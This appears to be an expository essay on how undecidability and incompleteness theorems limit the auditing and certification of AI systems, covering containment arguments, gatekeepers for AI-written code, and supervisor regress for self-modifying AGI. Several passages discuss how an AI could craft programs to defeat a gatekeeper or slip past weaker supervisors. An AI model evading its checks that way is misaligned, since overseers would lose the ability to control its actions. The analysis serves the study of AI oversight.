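# Which undecidability results constrain the auditing of learned AI systems

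## What an auditor asks of an AI system, and the theorems that bear on it

An audit of an AI system is an attempt to reach a justified verdict on whether the system has a stated property. Most audits rely on tests, which cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A proof would cover every input, so researchers have long wanted one. Some theorems in mathematical logic seem to limit such proofs. Between 1931 and 1955, Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing, Henry Gordon Rice and Martin Löb proved theorems about what no mechanical procedure can decide and what no formal theory can prove. Whether these theorems show that nobody can verify an AI system, or that an AI system cannot verify itself, as writers on AI often claim, depends on the exact conditions of each theorem and on what the auditor wants to know.

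A simple audit question is whether a model will ever output a certain forbidden string, such as a company's private signing key that the auditor fears got into the training data. This question leaves a good deal unspecified, even though it looks precise.

Suppose an auditor asks whether "this model" will "ever" output a particular key. "This model" may mean one file of numbers on the auditor's disk, or it may mean any model that a developer might submit next year, in which case the auditor needs a general method that works on systems nobody has built yet. "Ever" covers both the range of inputs and the length of the run. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4699 prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test but still finite. If prompts can be any length, there are infinitely many.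 The length of the run matters too, because a model that must stop after 500 tokens has either produced the key by then or not, while a model that works in a loop with no cap might produce it after a year. Most language models also choose each token partly at random, so the auditor has to decide whether producing the key must be impossible or only very improbable.

Somebody also has to carefully write the specification, which is the formal statement of the property that a checker works from. An exact match with the key is easy to define, but a check for that string would miss the key spelled backwards, which would do just as much harm. Finally, an auditor who must always answer yes or no has a harder job than one who may sometimes answer "don't know".

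### Programs as data, and kinds of verdict

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine, or a person with enough time and paper, can follow without using judgement. Until the 1930s this notion was informal, which was enough for proving that a method exists, because anyone who had one could show it. Proving that no method exists requires a precise definition of a method. Gödel, Church and Turing each proposed one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that these definitions are equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that they capture the informal notion.

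A program is an algorithm written in some language. Because it is text, another program can take it as input, as compilers and virus scanners do. A verifier is a program that takes a system as input and returns a verdict on it. A general-purpose language can express every algorithm, assuming no limit on memory or running time. This assumption is an idealisation, since every physical computer has finite memory, but the classic theorems depend on it.

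A property is decidable, for some class of programs, if there is a procedure that always stops and always answers yes or no correctly for every program in the class. It is confirmable if there is a procedure that eventually answers yes for every program with the property and never for a program without it, though on a program without it the procedure may run forever. (Logicians say "recursive" and "recursively enumerable".)

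An auditor can confirm that a program outputs the forbidden string on some input by running it for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If any input produces the string, this schedule finds it in finite time, because no single endless run can block the search. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved more generally that for any fixed number k, the property "the outputs include k" is confirmable. This search cannot confirm the opposite property, that the string never appears, because however long the auditor waits, the next step might still produce it. If a property and its opposite are both confirmable, the property is decidable, because the auditor can run both searches side by side until one finishes.

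A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property being checked, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines the terms this way for neural networks. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. A sound and complete verifier that always stops amounts to a decision procedure, because any system it does not certify must lack the property. Practical tools often give up completeness and keep soundness, so they need a third verdict. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, describes this verdict as a "don't know" state in which the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it.

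### Halting, and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. If some program H solved it, we could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H is wrong either way, because D stops only if H returned "runs forever" and loops only if H returned "halts". So H cannot exist. Church and Turing both published proofs of this result in 1936. The argument requires H to accept every program, including D, and the programming language to be rich enough to write D in. If a program does halt, we can still confirm it by running the program until it stops.

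Rice's theorem extends this from halting to almost every other question about what programs do. No procedure decides, for all programs of a general-purpose language, any non-trivial property of the function they compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. The requirement that it be a property of the function computed is stricter. Two programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs there, and equivalent programs must either all have the property or all lack it. In the wording of East Carolina University's *17.11 Rice's Theorem*, the set of programs with the property has to respect equivalence.

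The property "outputs the key on some input" meets the condition, but "contains the key in its source code" does not, and a text search can decide it. "Stops within a million steps on the empty input" also fails the condition, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. Running the program for a million steps decides that property.

The proof turns any decision procedure for such a property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a procedure decides some non-trivial property of the function a program computes. We can assume that a program that never halts on any input lacks the property; if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, which the procedure also decides. Because the property is non-trivial, some program B has it. For any program A and input i, we can write a program T that, on input x, first runs A on i, discards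 the result, and then runs B on x. If A halts on i, T computes the same function as B and so has the property. If A does not halt on i, T never halts on any input and so lacks the property. Applying the procedure to the text of T, without running T, would therefore determine whether A halts on i. No procedure can do this for every A and i, because the halting problem is undecidable.

For the signing key, B can be a one-line program that prints the key. A procedure that could tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs the key would then solve the halting problem. "Outputs the key on some input" is confirmable but not decidable, so "never outputs the key" is not confirmable. For programs in general, an auditor with enough time can therefore identify every program that outputs the key. No procedure can eventually clear every program that never outputs it without ever clearing one that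 does, though a sound verifier can clear some.

Rice showed that considering only programs that always halt does not remove the undecidability if the property concerns the set of outputs a program can produce. Take A and i as before, and let T, on input n, run A on i for n steps, then print the key if A has halted by then and a full stop otherwise. T halts on every input, and it prints the key for some n exactly when A halts on i. So even if a developer guarantees that every program submitted always stops, no procedure decides for all of them whether the key is among the possible outputs. The auditor can run such a program on any single input and read the result, but the question is undecidable because there are infinitely many inputs. Rice observed that the theorem holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which are, roughly, those that a programmer can compute with loops whose number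 of rounds is fixed before each loop starts.

Rice took his theorem to mean that there is no effective general method for getting information about a set from a program that generates it, but he added that there will be "special methods for particular functions".

### What a theory cannot prove

Gödel's theorems concern proof rather than procedures. They apply to a formal theory, which is a set of axioms with rules of inference, if it meets three conditions. First, the theory must be mechanically checkable, meaning that an algorithm can tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. Second, it must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Third, it must contain enough arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory with seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication,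 is enough for the first theorem. A theory about something else, such as sets, can also meet the third condition if one can translate Robinson arithmetic into it.

Every theory meeting these conditions leaves some arithmetical sentence neither proved nor refuted. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936. Adding that sentence as an axiom does not make the theory complete, because the theorem applies again to the enlarged theory. By the second incompleteness theorem, such a theory, if consistent, does not prove the sentence expressing its own consistency. The standard proofs of the second theorem need somewhat more arithmetic than Robinson's.

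Some formal systems of mathematics are complete, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems do not apply to them. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for the theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. Popular statements of Gödel's theorems tend to drop the conditions that exclude such systems. For example, Wolchover (2026) writes in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that no formal system of mathematics "can ever be complete".

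The theorems are also relative to a theory. A sentence that one theory leaves open is provable in another, trivially if the other has it as an axiom. Sometimes another theory can prove the sentence without assuming it. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, is consistent, using a principle of induction that Peano arithmetic does not prove.

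Löb's theorem, from 1955, limits what a theory can prove about its own reliability. A theory's reflection principle states that whatever the theory proves is true. No single sentence of arithmetic can express this, because no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth. Logicians therefore write the principle as a list of sentences, one for each sentence P: "if this theory proves P, then P". All of these sentences are true if the theory is sound, but by Löb's theorem it can prove only those for which it already proves P. The instances it can prove therefore add nothing to what it already proves. This matters to any reasoner that must rely on proofs it has not yet seen.

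Besides Gödel's requirements, the theorem needs the formula that stands for "provable" to behave properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three conditions for Peano arithmetic:

- If the theory proves A, it also proves that A is provable.
- The theory proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable.
- The theory proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

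Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's. If P is "0 = 1", the reflection sentence for P amounts to the statement that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this sentence also proves 0 = 1.

"Undecidable" has two meanings here. A problem is undecidable if no procedure gives the right answer in all of its infinitely many cases; the halting problem is an example. A single sentence is undecidable in a particular theory if that theory neither proves nor refutes it, though a different theory may well do so.

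Because halting is undecidable, any mechanically checkable theory that proves only true sentences about halting must leave some sentences of the form "A halts on i" unsettled. If it settled them all, a program could decide halting by listing the theory's proofs until it found a proof or a refutation of the sentence in question.

Consider a program that lists the theorems of ZFC, the set theory mathematicians usually take as their foundation, and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but by the second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove that it does. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built a small machine on this principle in 2016, and Stefan O'Rear soon cut it down to 1,919 states. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an extended version of a programming talk, compares that size to 100 or 200 lines of Python. ZFC with the extra axiom "ZFC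 is consistent" proves that the program never stops, so the talk overstates the result when it concludes that mathematics is not powerful enough ever to prove how the program behaves. An auditor would need a reason to accept the extra axiom, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether there is one.

### Finite networks, and the cost of an answer

A trained neural network is a finite list of numbers, called weights, together with a finite calculation that uses them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed unless someone trains the network further. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) treats a network as a function that turns a list of m numbers into a list of n numbers by passing it through layers. An affine layer multiplies the incoming values by weights, sums the products and adds a constant. A non-linear layer then applies a non-linear function, most commonly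 the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In a feed-forward network, values pass through each layer once and the calculation ends.

A language model takes the text so far, encoded as numbers, and outputs a score for each possible next token. To write a reply, the surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The software, not the weights, determines how many times this repeats.

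A property of a network is usually defined as a region of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, and the verifier must show that every input in the region leads to a permitted output. A sound verifier can fail to prove a true property. For example, a network might have one input x, between 0 and 1, and two separate units that each compute ReLU(x), with the output being the first minus the second. The output is always 0. A verifier that keeps only a range of possible values for each unit will find that both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1. It can certify that the output stays below 2 but not that it stays below 0.5, because the two ranges don't record that the units are always equal. This method of computing sets that are certain to contain the true values but may be too wide is called abstract interpretation.

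Where a question has only finitely many cases, and each case takes finitely many steps, trying them all is a decision procedure. What matters then is the price. Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory that the best algorithm needs as the input gets longer. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, and "exponential" means bounded by 2 raised to such a power. Six classes of yes-or-no problems come up in work on verification:

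- P: an algorithm finds the answer in polynomial time.
- NP: every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP: every "no" has such a piece of evidence.
- PSPACE: an algorithm finds the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXPTIME: every "yes" has evidence, perhaps exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.
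- EXPSPACE: an algorithm finds the answer with an exponential amount of memory.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates NP with a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a very long search to solve but can be checked at a glance once finished. An auditor's evidence is usually an input that makes the model misbehave. The claim "Some prompt of at most 1,000 tokens makes the model print the key" has the form of an NP question if running the model once takes little computation, because anyone who has such a prompt can confirm the claim by running the model on it. "No such prompt exists" has the form of a coNP question, since a single prompt would refute it, and there may be no short proof that it is true.

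A problem is hard for a class if one can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time without changing the answer. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The proof of Rice's theorem used the same kind of translation to turn a question about A halting into a question about T. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers or complete theories. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause is built from three variables or their negations.

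A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but whether P equals NP remains open, as Lance Fortnow noted last month in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Problems that are hard for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE, the largest classes on the list, are known to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

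A problem can be NP-hard without needing exponential time, though people often treat the two as equivalent. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that 3-SAT, which is NP-hard, does not need time exponential in the number of variables, as many researchers had assumed it did. The proof gives an algorithm whose running time, set out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), grows more slowly than any such exponential. This has had no practical effect so far, because on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory the algorithm tries every possibility, as Szeider (2026) worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Hardness results also concern the worst case. They limit any algorithm that must solve every instance of a problem, but they do not determine how long it will take to check the particular network being audited.

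## The view that undecidability rules out certifying AI

Some researchers think a sufficiently capable AI system must be judged by its worst case. Such a system could run any program, they argue, so anyone who certifies it must be able to certify every program, which Rice's theorem makes impossible. Researchers who make this argument differ on which systems it covers and on how much they concede.

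### Containment and the halting problem

The best-known version of this view comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. Containing it means stopping it from acting whenever its actions would harm people, and letting it act otherwise. The paper assumes, in the auditor's favor, that someone can express a perfectly reliable strategy for preventing harm in a precise programming language, which sets aside disputes about what counts as harm. The strategy needs a function Harm(R, D), which takes a program R and its input D (here, the state of the world) and returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" otherwise. A second function, Control, uses this answer to block R or let it run.

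The proof that Harm cannot exist follows the proof of Rice's theorem, with harm in place of printing the key. Let HarmHumans be an explicit routine that harms people and takes a finite time. HaltHarm takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then calls HarmHumans. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with no connection to the outside world, so running T harms nobody, and HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. A Harm function that was always right would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so neither Harm nor Control, which depends on Harm, can exist.

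To extend their argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the program R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given to it as data, and that D includes every input such a machine could receive. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under those restrictions. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that their conclusion depends on the assumption about simulating a universal machine and its inputs.

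The theorem covers all pairs of programs and inputs, but its proof uses only one program, HaltHarm, and varies the input. So even for a single program whose text the auditor knows completely, there may be no procedure that decides, for each input, whether harm will follow. This makes the result harder to dismiss as a remark about programs nobody would write. However, an auditor can still tell that HaltHarm could cause harm, since T might be a machine that stops immediately, and can refuse to run it at all. But no procedure can let HaltHarm run on exactly those inputs where it is harmless.

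Alfonseca and colleagues concede that their result rules out only a single algorithm that works in every case. In practice, they write, the best we can hope for is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. (A sound verifier that may answer "don't know" avoids even that error.) They also note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are right to be confident about most of them. They doubt that this confidence carries over to a superintelligence, because learning systems adapt in ways that are hard to predict.

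The busy beaver problem, their own illustration, has since turned out better for auditors than they expected. Among the Turing machines with n states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most symbols on the tape. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every n. In 1963 Tibor Radó, who invented the busy beaver game, called even the four-state case "entirely hopeless". By 2021 mathematicians knew the busy beavers up to four states, and about 40 machines with five states remained unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled the five-state case. Its proof, which the proof assistant Coq has checked, establishes for each of 181,385,789 machines whether it halts. Programs that each decide one large family of machines settled most of them. Nearly all of these programs use abstract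 interpretation, the method that verifiers use on neural networks. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs.

The lack of a general procedure did not stop people from settling every case of a given size. It does mean that the methods must keep changing, and some six-state machines already encode what look like hard mathematical problems. Alfonseca and colleagues had acknowledged that the problem may be decidable for a given n, but wrote that the complexity of the algorithm has to increase without bound as n does.

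In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey several dozen impossibility results, including the containment theorem, which they class as a corollary of Rice's theorem. They conclude that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security, but they also find that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on too many unstated assumptions, to apply widely.

### Rulebooks backed by certificates

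Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, starts from a more ordinary situation. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper is judging the assistant's code and not the assistant, so it does not matter here whether a neural network can itself run arbitrary programs. The code is in a general-purpose language, and the gatekeeper may read it and run it in isolation for as long as it likes. There are three separate requirements:

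- Safety: the program never performs a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1.
- Response: the program eventually gives a valid answer to every request.

The gatekeeper has two rulebooks for each requirement, one describing the permitted programs and the other describing the forbidden ones. Every verdict must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a checking program can always accept or reject in finite time, though the search for a certificate may never end. For example, a certificate that a program opens the safe could be the number of steps it takes to do so, which the checker would verify by running the program for that many steps.

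A rulebook of this kind can describe a set of programs if and only if the set is confirmable. With a rulebook, we can confirm that a program is covered by trying certificates one after another. If we instead have a procedure that confirms membership in the set, the number of steps it takes on a program can serve as that program's certificate. If a requirement's rulebooks for compliance and violation were both exact, we could confirm either outcome, so the requirement would be decidable.

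To show that this is impossible, Pérez-Acle constructs programs whose status depends on whether some other program A halts on an input i:

| Requirement | What the program does | If A never halts on i | If A halts on i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Runs A on i, then opens the safe | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Confidentiality | Runs A on i, then publishes the secret bit | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Confidentiality | If the secret is 0, publishes 0 at once; if it is 1, runs A on i first, then publishes 0 | Forbidden | Permitted |
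| Response | On request n, runs A on i for n steps; loops forever if A has halted by then, otherwise answers | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Response | Runs A on i, then answers | Forbidden | Permitted |

No procedure can confirm, for every A and i, that A never halts on i. So a category is not confirmable if a program falls into it when A never halts. The third column contains "permitted" for all three requirements, and also "forbidden" for confidentiality and response. The only confirmable category is therefore the unsafe programs, which the gatekeeper can find by running each program until the safe opens.

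Nobody can confirm every leak of a secret. If the program publishes a 0 for one secret and a 1 for the other, anyone can verify the leak. The difficulty arises when the run with one secret has published a value and the run with the other has not. The second run may publish nothing more, which would reveal the secret, or it may only be slow. Pérez-Acle assumes an observer who sees the published values but has no clock and cannot tell a stopped program from a slow one, and notes that a different observer could change the result.

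In general, a requirement about visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when some finite record of that behaviour can show that it is met, whatever the program does afterwards, and a program can list all such records. A requirement that a program call an audit routine on a particular input is therefore confirmable. A requirement that a program never do something is not, as in the signing key case. Nor is a requirement that every request eventually get an answer, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write requirements to ask, where they can, for something the program visibly does.

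A sound rulebook always omits some safe programs, and we can write one down. This program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can work with its own text. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so a sound rulebook cannot certify it. The search therefore never ends, and the safe stays shut. The program only has to be longer than the rulebook's checker by a fixed amount. For four simple checkers, between 64 and 409 characters long, the program was between 938 and 949 characters longer than the checker.

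A program can be hard to certify even if it doesn't refer to itself. Another of the paper's examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is true if and only if this program never opens the safe. Tests of up to a million steps reveal no fault, and certifying the program as safe would require a proof of the conjecture, although anyone can understand the code.

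### Time limits and partial lists

Real programs run under time limits, and a limit makes all three requirements decidable, provided that the gatekeeper judges only what happens before the limit. To find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can be always right and much faster than this. For any gatekeeper, we can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own text, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if the verdict is "forbidden". If the verdict arrives early enough for the program to act on it within T steps, the verdict is wrong. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore take about T steps on this program, allowing for the overhead of running one program inside another, even though the program's text grows only with the logarithm of T. A gatekeeper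 that is faster on every program must sometimes make a mistake or give no answer.

Pérez-Acle concludes that for programs with m bits of memory, "finite does not mean feasible". Such a program has at most 2^m configurations. If it has not opened the safe after 2^m steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never open it, so the question is decidable. The paper claims that always answering it correctly takes around 2^m steps. The proof does not quite establish this, because the hard program has to run the checker, and the checker may need far more than m bits of memory. An unconditional bound of this size for programs that stay within m bits would show that P differs from PSPACE, which is an open problem. The argument does show that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits or more itself. An auditor with a bigger computer can meet that requirement.

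The paper's last theorem covers a gatekeeper that must admit certain programs, must refuse the forbidden ones, and may do either with the rest. If it must always reach a verdict, it can meet these requirements exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must admit and no forbidden program. If it may leave some programs waiting indefinitely, a confirmable set is enough. The requirements are impossible to meet only when the gatekeeper must admit every safe program. The Linux kernel's verifier avoids that requirement by admitting only the extension programs it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with its own proof, which the gatekeeper checks.

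### Random programs and hostile ones

These theorems concern the worst case, so Pérez-Acle also measured how often simple tests fail on programs that nobody designed to defeat them. The experiment ran 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, on a very simple machine with a few registers for storing numbers. A bounded test ran each program for a set number of steps, from 4 up to 4,096, and permitted it if no violation had appeared by then. The error counts included only programs whose true status the experiment could establish, for instance because they halted or returned to an earlier configuration.

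Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those could be detected early. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly permitted 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

For confidentiality, by contrast, the test kept wrongly forbidding a small share of compliant programs however long it ran, between 0.03% and 0.37% depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly forbade 5,434 programs. Each of them published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped.

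A further experiment tested each of eight gatekeepers on programs written to defeat it, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, were always wrong. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical".

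How far this should reassure an auditor depends on the kind of program an AI system writes. The random programs are a poor guide, because purposeful software contains many countdowns, date checks and rare conditions that random strings of instructions seldom produce. Pérez-Acle accepts that other populations of programs would give other rates and makes no claim about deployed agents. A system trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper would have good reason to write a hostile one, though the construction in the proof requires a working copy of the gatekeeper's code.

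The paper's theorems on certificates apply to a real system only if the programs are in a general-purpose language with no fixed limit on running time, the requirement concerns visible behaviour rather than the text of the code, and every rule has evidence that a machine can check.

### Every finite machine, and every later version

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim, that no algorithm can certify an AGI as permanently safe. The paper defines an AGI as a system that can compute anything computable and modify itself without restriction. It uses Rice's theorem for the case of unlimited inputs and running time. One objection is that real hardware is finite. Melo and colleagues (2025) also proposed avoiding undecidability by building only machines that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita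 responds with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the relation "is connected to". A sentence of first-order logic, which can include phrases like "every object" or "some object", is either true or false in a given structure, and we can find out which by going through the objects. But if the language has a symbol for at least one relation between two objects, no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures.

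The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M. The objects stand for moments in time and positions on the tape, and the relations record M's state, the position it is reading and the symbol at each position at each moment. The sentence requires that the run begins correctly, that each moment follows from the one before by M's rules, and that M halts at some moment. If M halts, its run gives a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M never halts, no such structure exists, so the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure. A procedure that could confirm every sentence true in all finite structures could therefore confirm that M never halts, for any M that doesn't.

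Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible configuration of hardware and environment, and the sentence as the specification. It follows that no procedure can confirm every specification that holds on all finite configurations. An AGI needs a guarantee this broad, the paper argues, because it may modify itself into any of those configurations. The paper concedes that exhaustive search decides the question for one fixed finite structure, though at a cost that is PSPACE-hard in the worst case for specifications in a richer logic. (It adds that no method could then beat exponential time unless P equals PSPACE. This doesn't follow, because P and PSPACE being different would exclude only polynomial time.)

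Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general method that would work for every specification over structures of every finite size. If the auditor sets an upper limit on size, say the largest computer anyone could build, only finitely many structures remain and the question is decidable, however much computation that takes. If the auditor has one specification in mind, there is a single statement to prove, and mathematicians often prove single statements about all finite graphs or all finite groups.

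The second part of the paper concerns self-modification. Let F be a procedure that takes the text of a program and returns the text of its successor. Gumbau Mezquita considers whether a program keeps its safety status under F, meaning that the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. If the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, this is a property of the function the program computes, and Rice's theorem applies as long as the property is non-trivial. To ensure non-triviality, the paper's theorem assumes that a program which never answers anything counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, no procedure can decide for every program whether F preserves its status. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also treats verification as a question about two programs, an agent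 and its proposed modification, and uses Kleene's recursion theorem to construct its hard cases. Both results concern what an algorithm can decide about a modification, which is a separate issue from the difficulty Löb's theorem poses for a system that has to trust its own proofs.

The theorem does not establish Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that, even when we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after its next modification. That conclusion would limit lasting certificates to systems that have stopped changing what they compute. In the paper's own example, "safe" means answering every request, and F produces a successor that answers at most request 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so an auditor who knows that the current system is safe can be certain that it will not be safe after the modification. The auditor cannot decide in general whether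 the current system is safe.

Other modifications do cause the problem the paper describes. Suppose "safe" means answering 0 to request 0, and the successor handles request 0 as the original handled request 1. Knowing that the original is safe then doesn't show that the successor is, because the original's answer to request 1 could be anything. But if F never changes the answer to request 0, an auditor can certify the system once, and the certification will hold however many times the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita concedes something close to this, writing that a small, fixed set of permitted modifications may escape the theorem, with some loss of capacity for self-improvement.

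### Supervisors of supervisors

Several proposals for overseeing powerful AI rely on systems that check one another. In AI safety via debate, for example, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Gumbau Mezquita argues that all such schemes face a dilemma when used to certify an AGI. A supervisor weaker than the AGI can examine only a limited part of its behaviour, so it will miss a modification that changes a single answer outside that part. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this must be an AGI itself, and so needs its own supervisor. However many levels we add, the top supervisor remains uncertified, and every level below depends on it.

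Gumbau Mezquita grants that extra supervisors can make undetected failures rarer in practice and that none of these theorems shows that a self-modifying system is unsafe. On this account, it is an empirical question whether a given system ever fails in the way its supervisors cannot detect.

The regress also depends on two assumptions about supervisors. The first is that each supervisor modifies itself in ways that could undermine its own reliability. Without this assumption, the theorem about modification does not apply, and a fixed proof checker, like the one in proof-carrying code, does not modify itself. The second is that a weaker supervisor can only observe what a system does on a limited set of inputs. This is true of a supervisor that tests the system, but not of one that reads its code. One of the simple checkers in the experiments by Pérez-Acle certifies a program only if the forbidden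 operation appears nowhere in its text. This checker is far less capable than many of the programs it checks, and it rejects many harmless ones, but each certificate it issues holds for every input.

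## The view that the theorems leave a chosen, finite system open to audit

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but not a proof about one particular program. Researchers who think AI systems remain open to proof start from the facts that an auditor usually has one particular system to judge and that its developer could have built it differently.

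The disagreement recurs on internet forums. The opening post of the thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* discusses thought experiments in which one AI agent reads another's source code to learn how it makes decisions. The poster objects that Rice's theorem makes this impossible, and that an agent could not even learn this about itself. One reply mentions a program whose only instruction is "return 0", which plainly halts even though the halting problem is undecidable. Another, from a co-author of the Cambridge response to Alfonseca and colleagues, objects that the poster's reasoning would mean that nobody can show anything about any program.

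A single yes-or-no question, such as whether one particular program ever prints the signing key, is always decidable in Rice's sense. Either the procedure that always answers yes or the one that always answers no is correct, so a decision procedure exists even if we don't know which it is. A problem can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many cases, which may be different programs or, as with HaltHarm, different inputs to the same program. The risk with a single question is that the auditor's theory may be unable to prove either answer, as with ZFC and the 1,919-state machine. When an auditor fails to find a proof, Rice's theorem does not help determine whether the theory has none or the auditor has not looked hard enough.

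### Four questions for an impossibility claim

When someone claims that undecidability forbids an audit, four questions help to test the claim:

1. Does it concern all programs, or only this one?
2. Are the inputs and the running time unbounded, or is there a limit on both?
3. Must every verdict be exact, or may the auditor refuse to certify a system that is in fact safe?
4. Is the property about what the system does, or about the text of its code?

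Rice's theorem supports the claim only if the claim is about exact verdicts, for all programs, on a property of their behaviour, and if the inputs or the running time are unlimited. Only one of these two needs to be unlimited, because halting is undecidable even for programs that take no input, and the question about the key is undecidable even for programs that always stop.

A blog post, *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), claims that nobody can guarantee that a language model will never output a sentence advocating violence. The proof works like the one for HaltHarm, with a "language model" that simulates a Turing machine and prints such a sentence if the machine halts. The proof does rule out an oracle that correctly judges every such program, with runs of any length. The post concludes that even simple forms of alignment are impossible, but this does not follow. Although the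 product would be dull, a company could guarantee that its model never advocates violence by restricting it to a thousand replies that its staff have checked.

The paper *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. If a system can run any program, some questions about it are undecidable, but others have easy answers. A desktop computer with no network hardware can run any program that fits in its memory, and we can predict that none of them will send an email.

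For systems that do not modify themselves, Gumbau Mezquita states the result more carefully, saying that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". This result does not apply to an auditor who may refuse safe systems, because that auditor has given up completeness.

### Bounded claims are always provable

Incompleteness is no obstacle either if both the inputs and the running time have a limit. Suppose a model always picks the token with the highest score. If its first 500 tokens of output do not contain the key on any prompt of at most 1,000 tokens, then even Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory with seven axioms, proves this.

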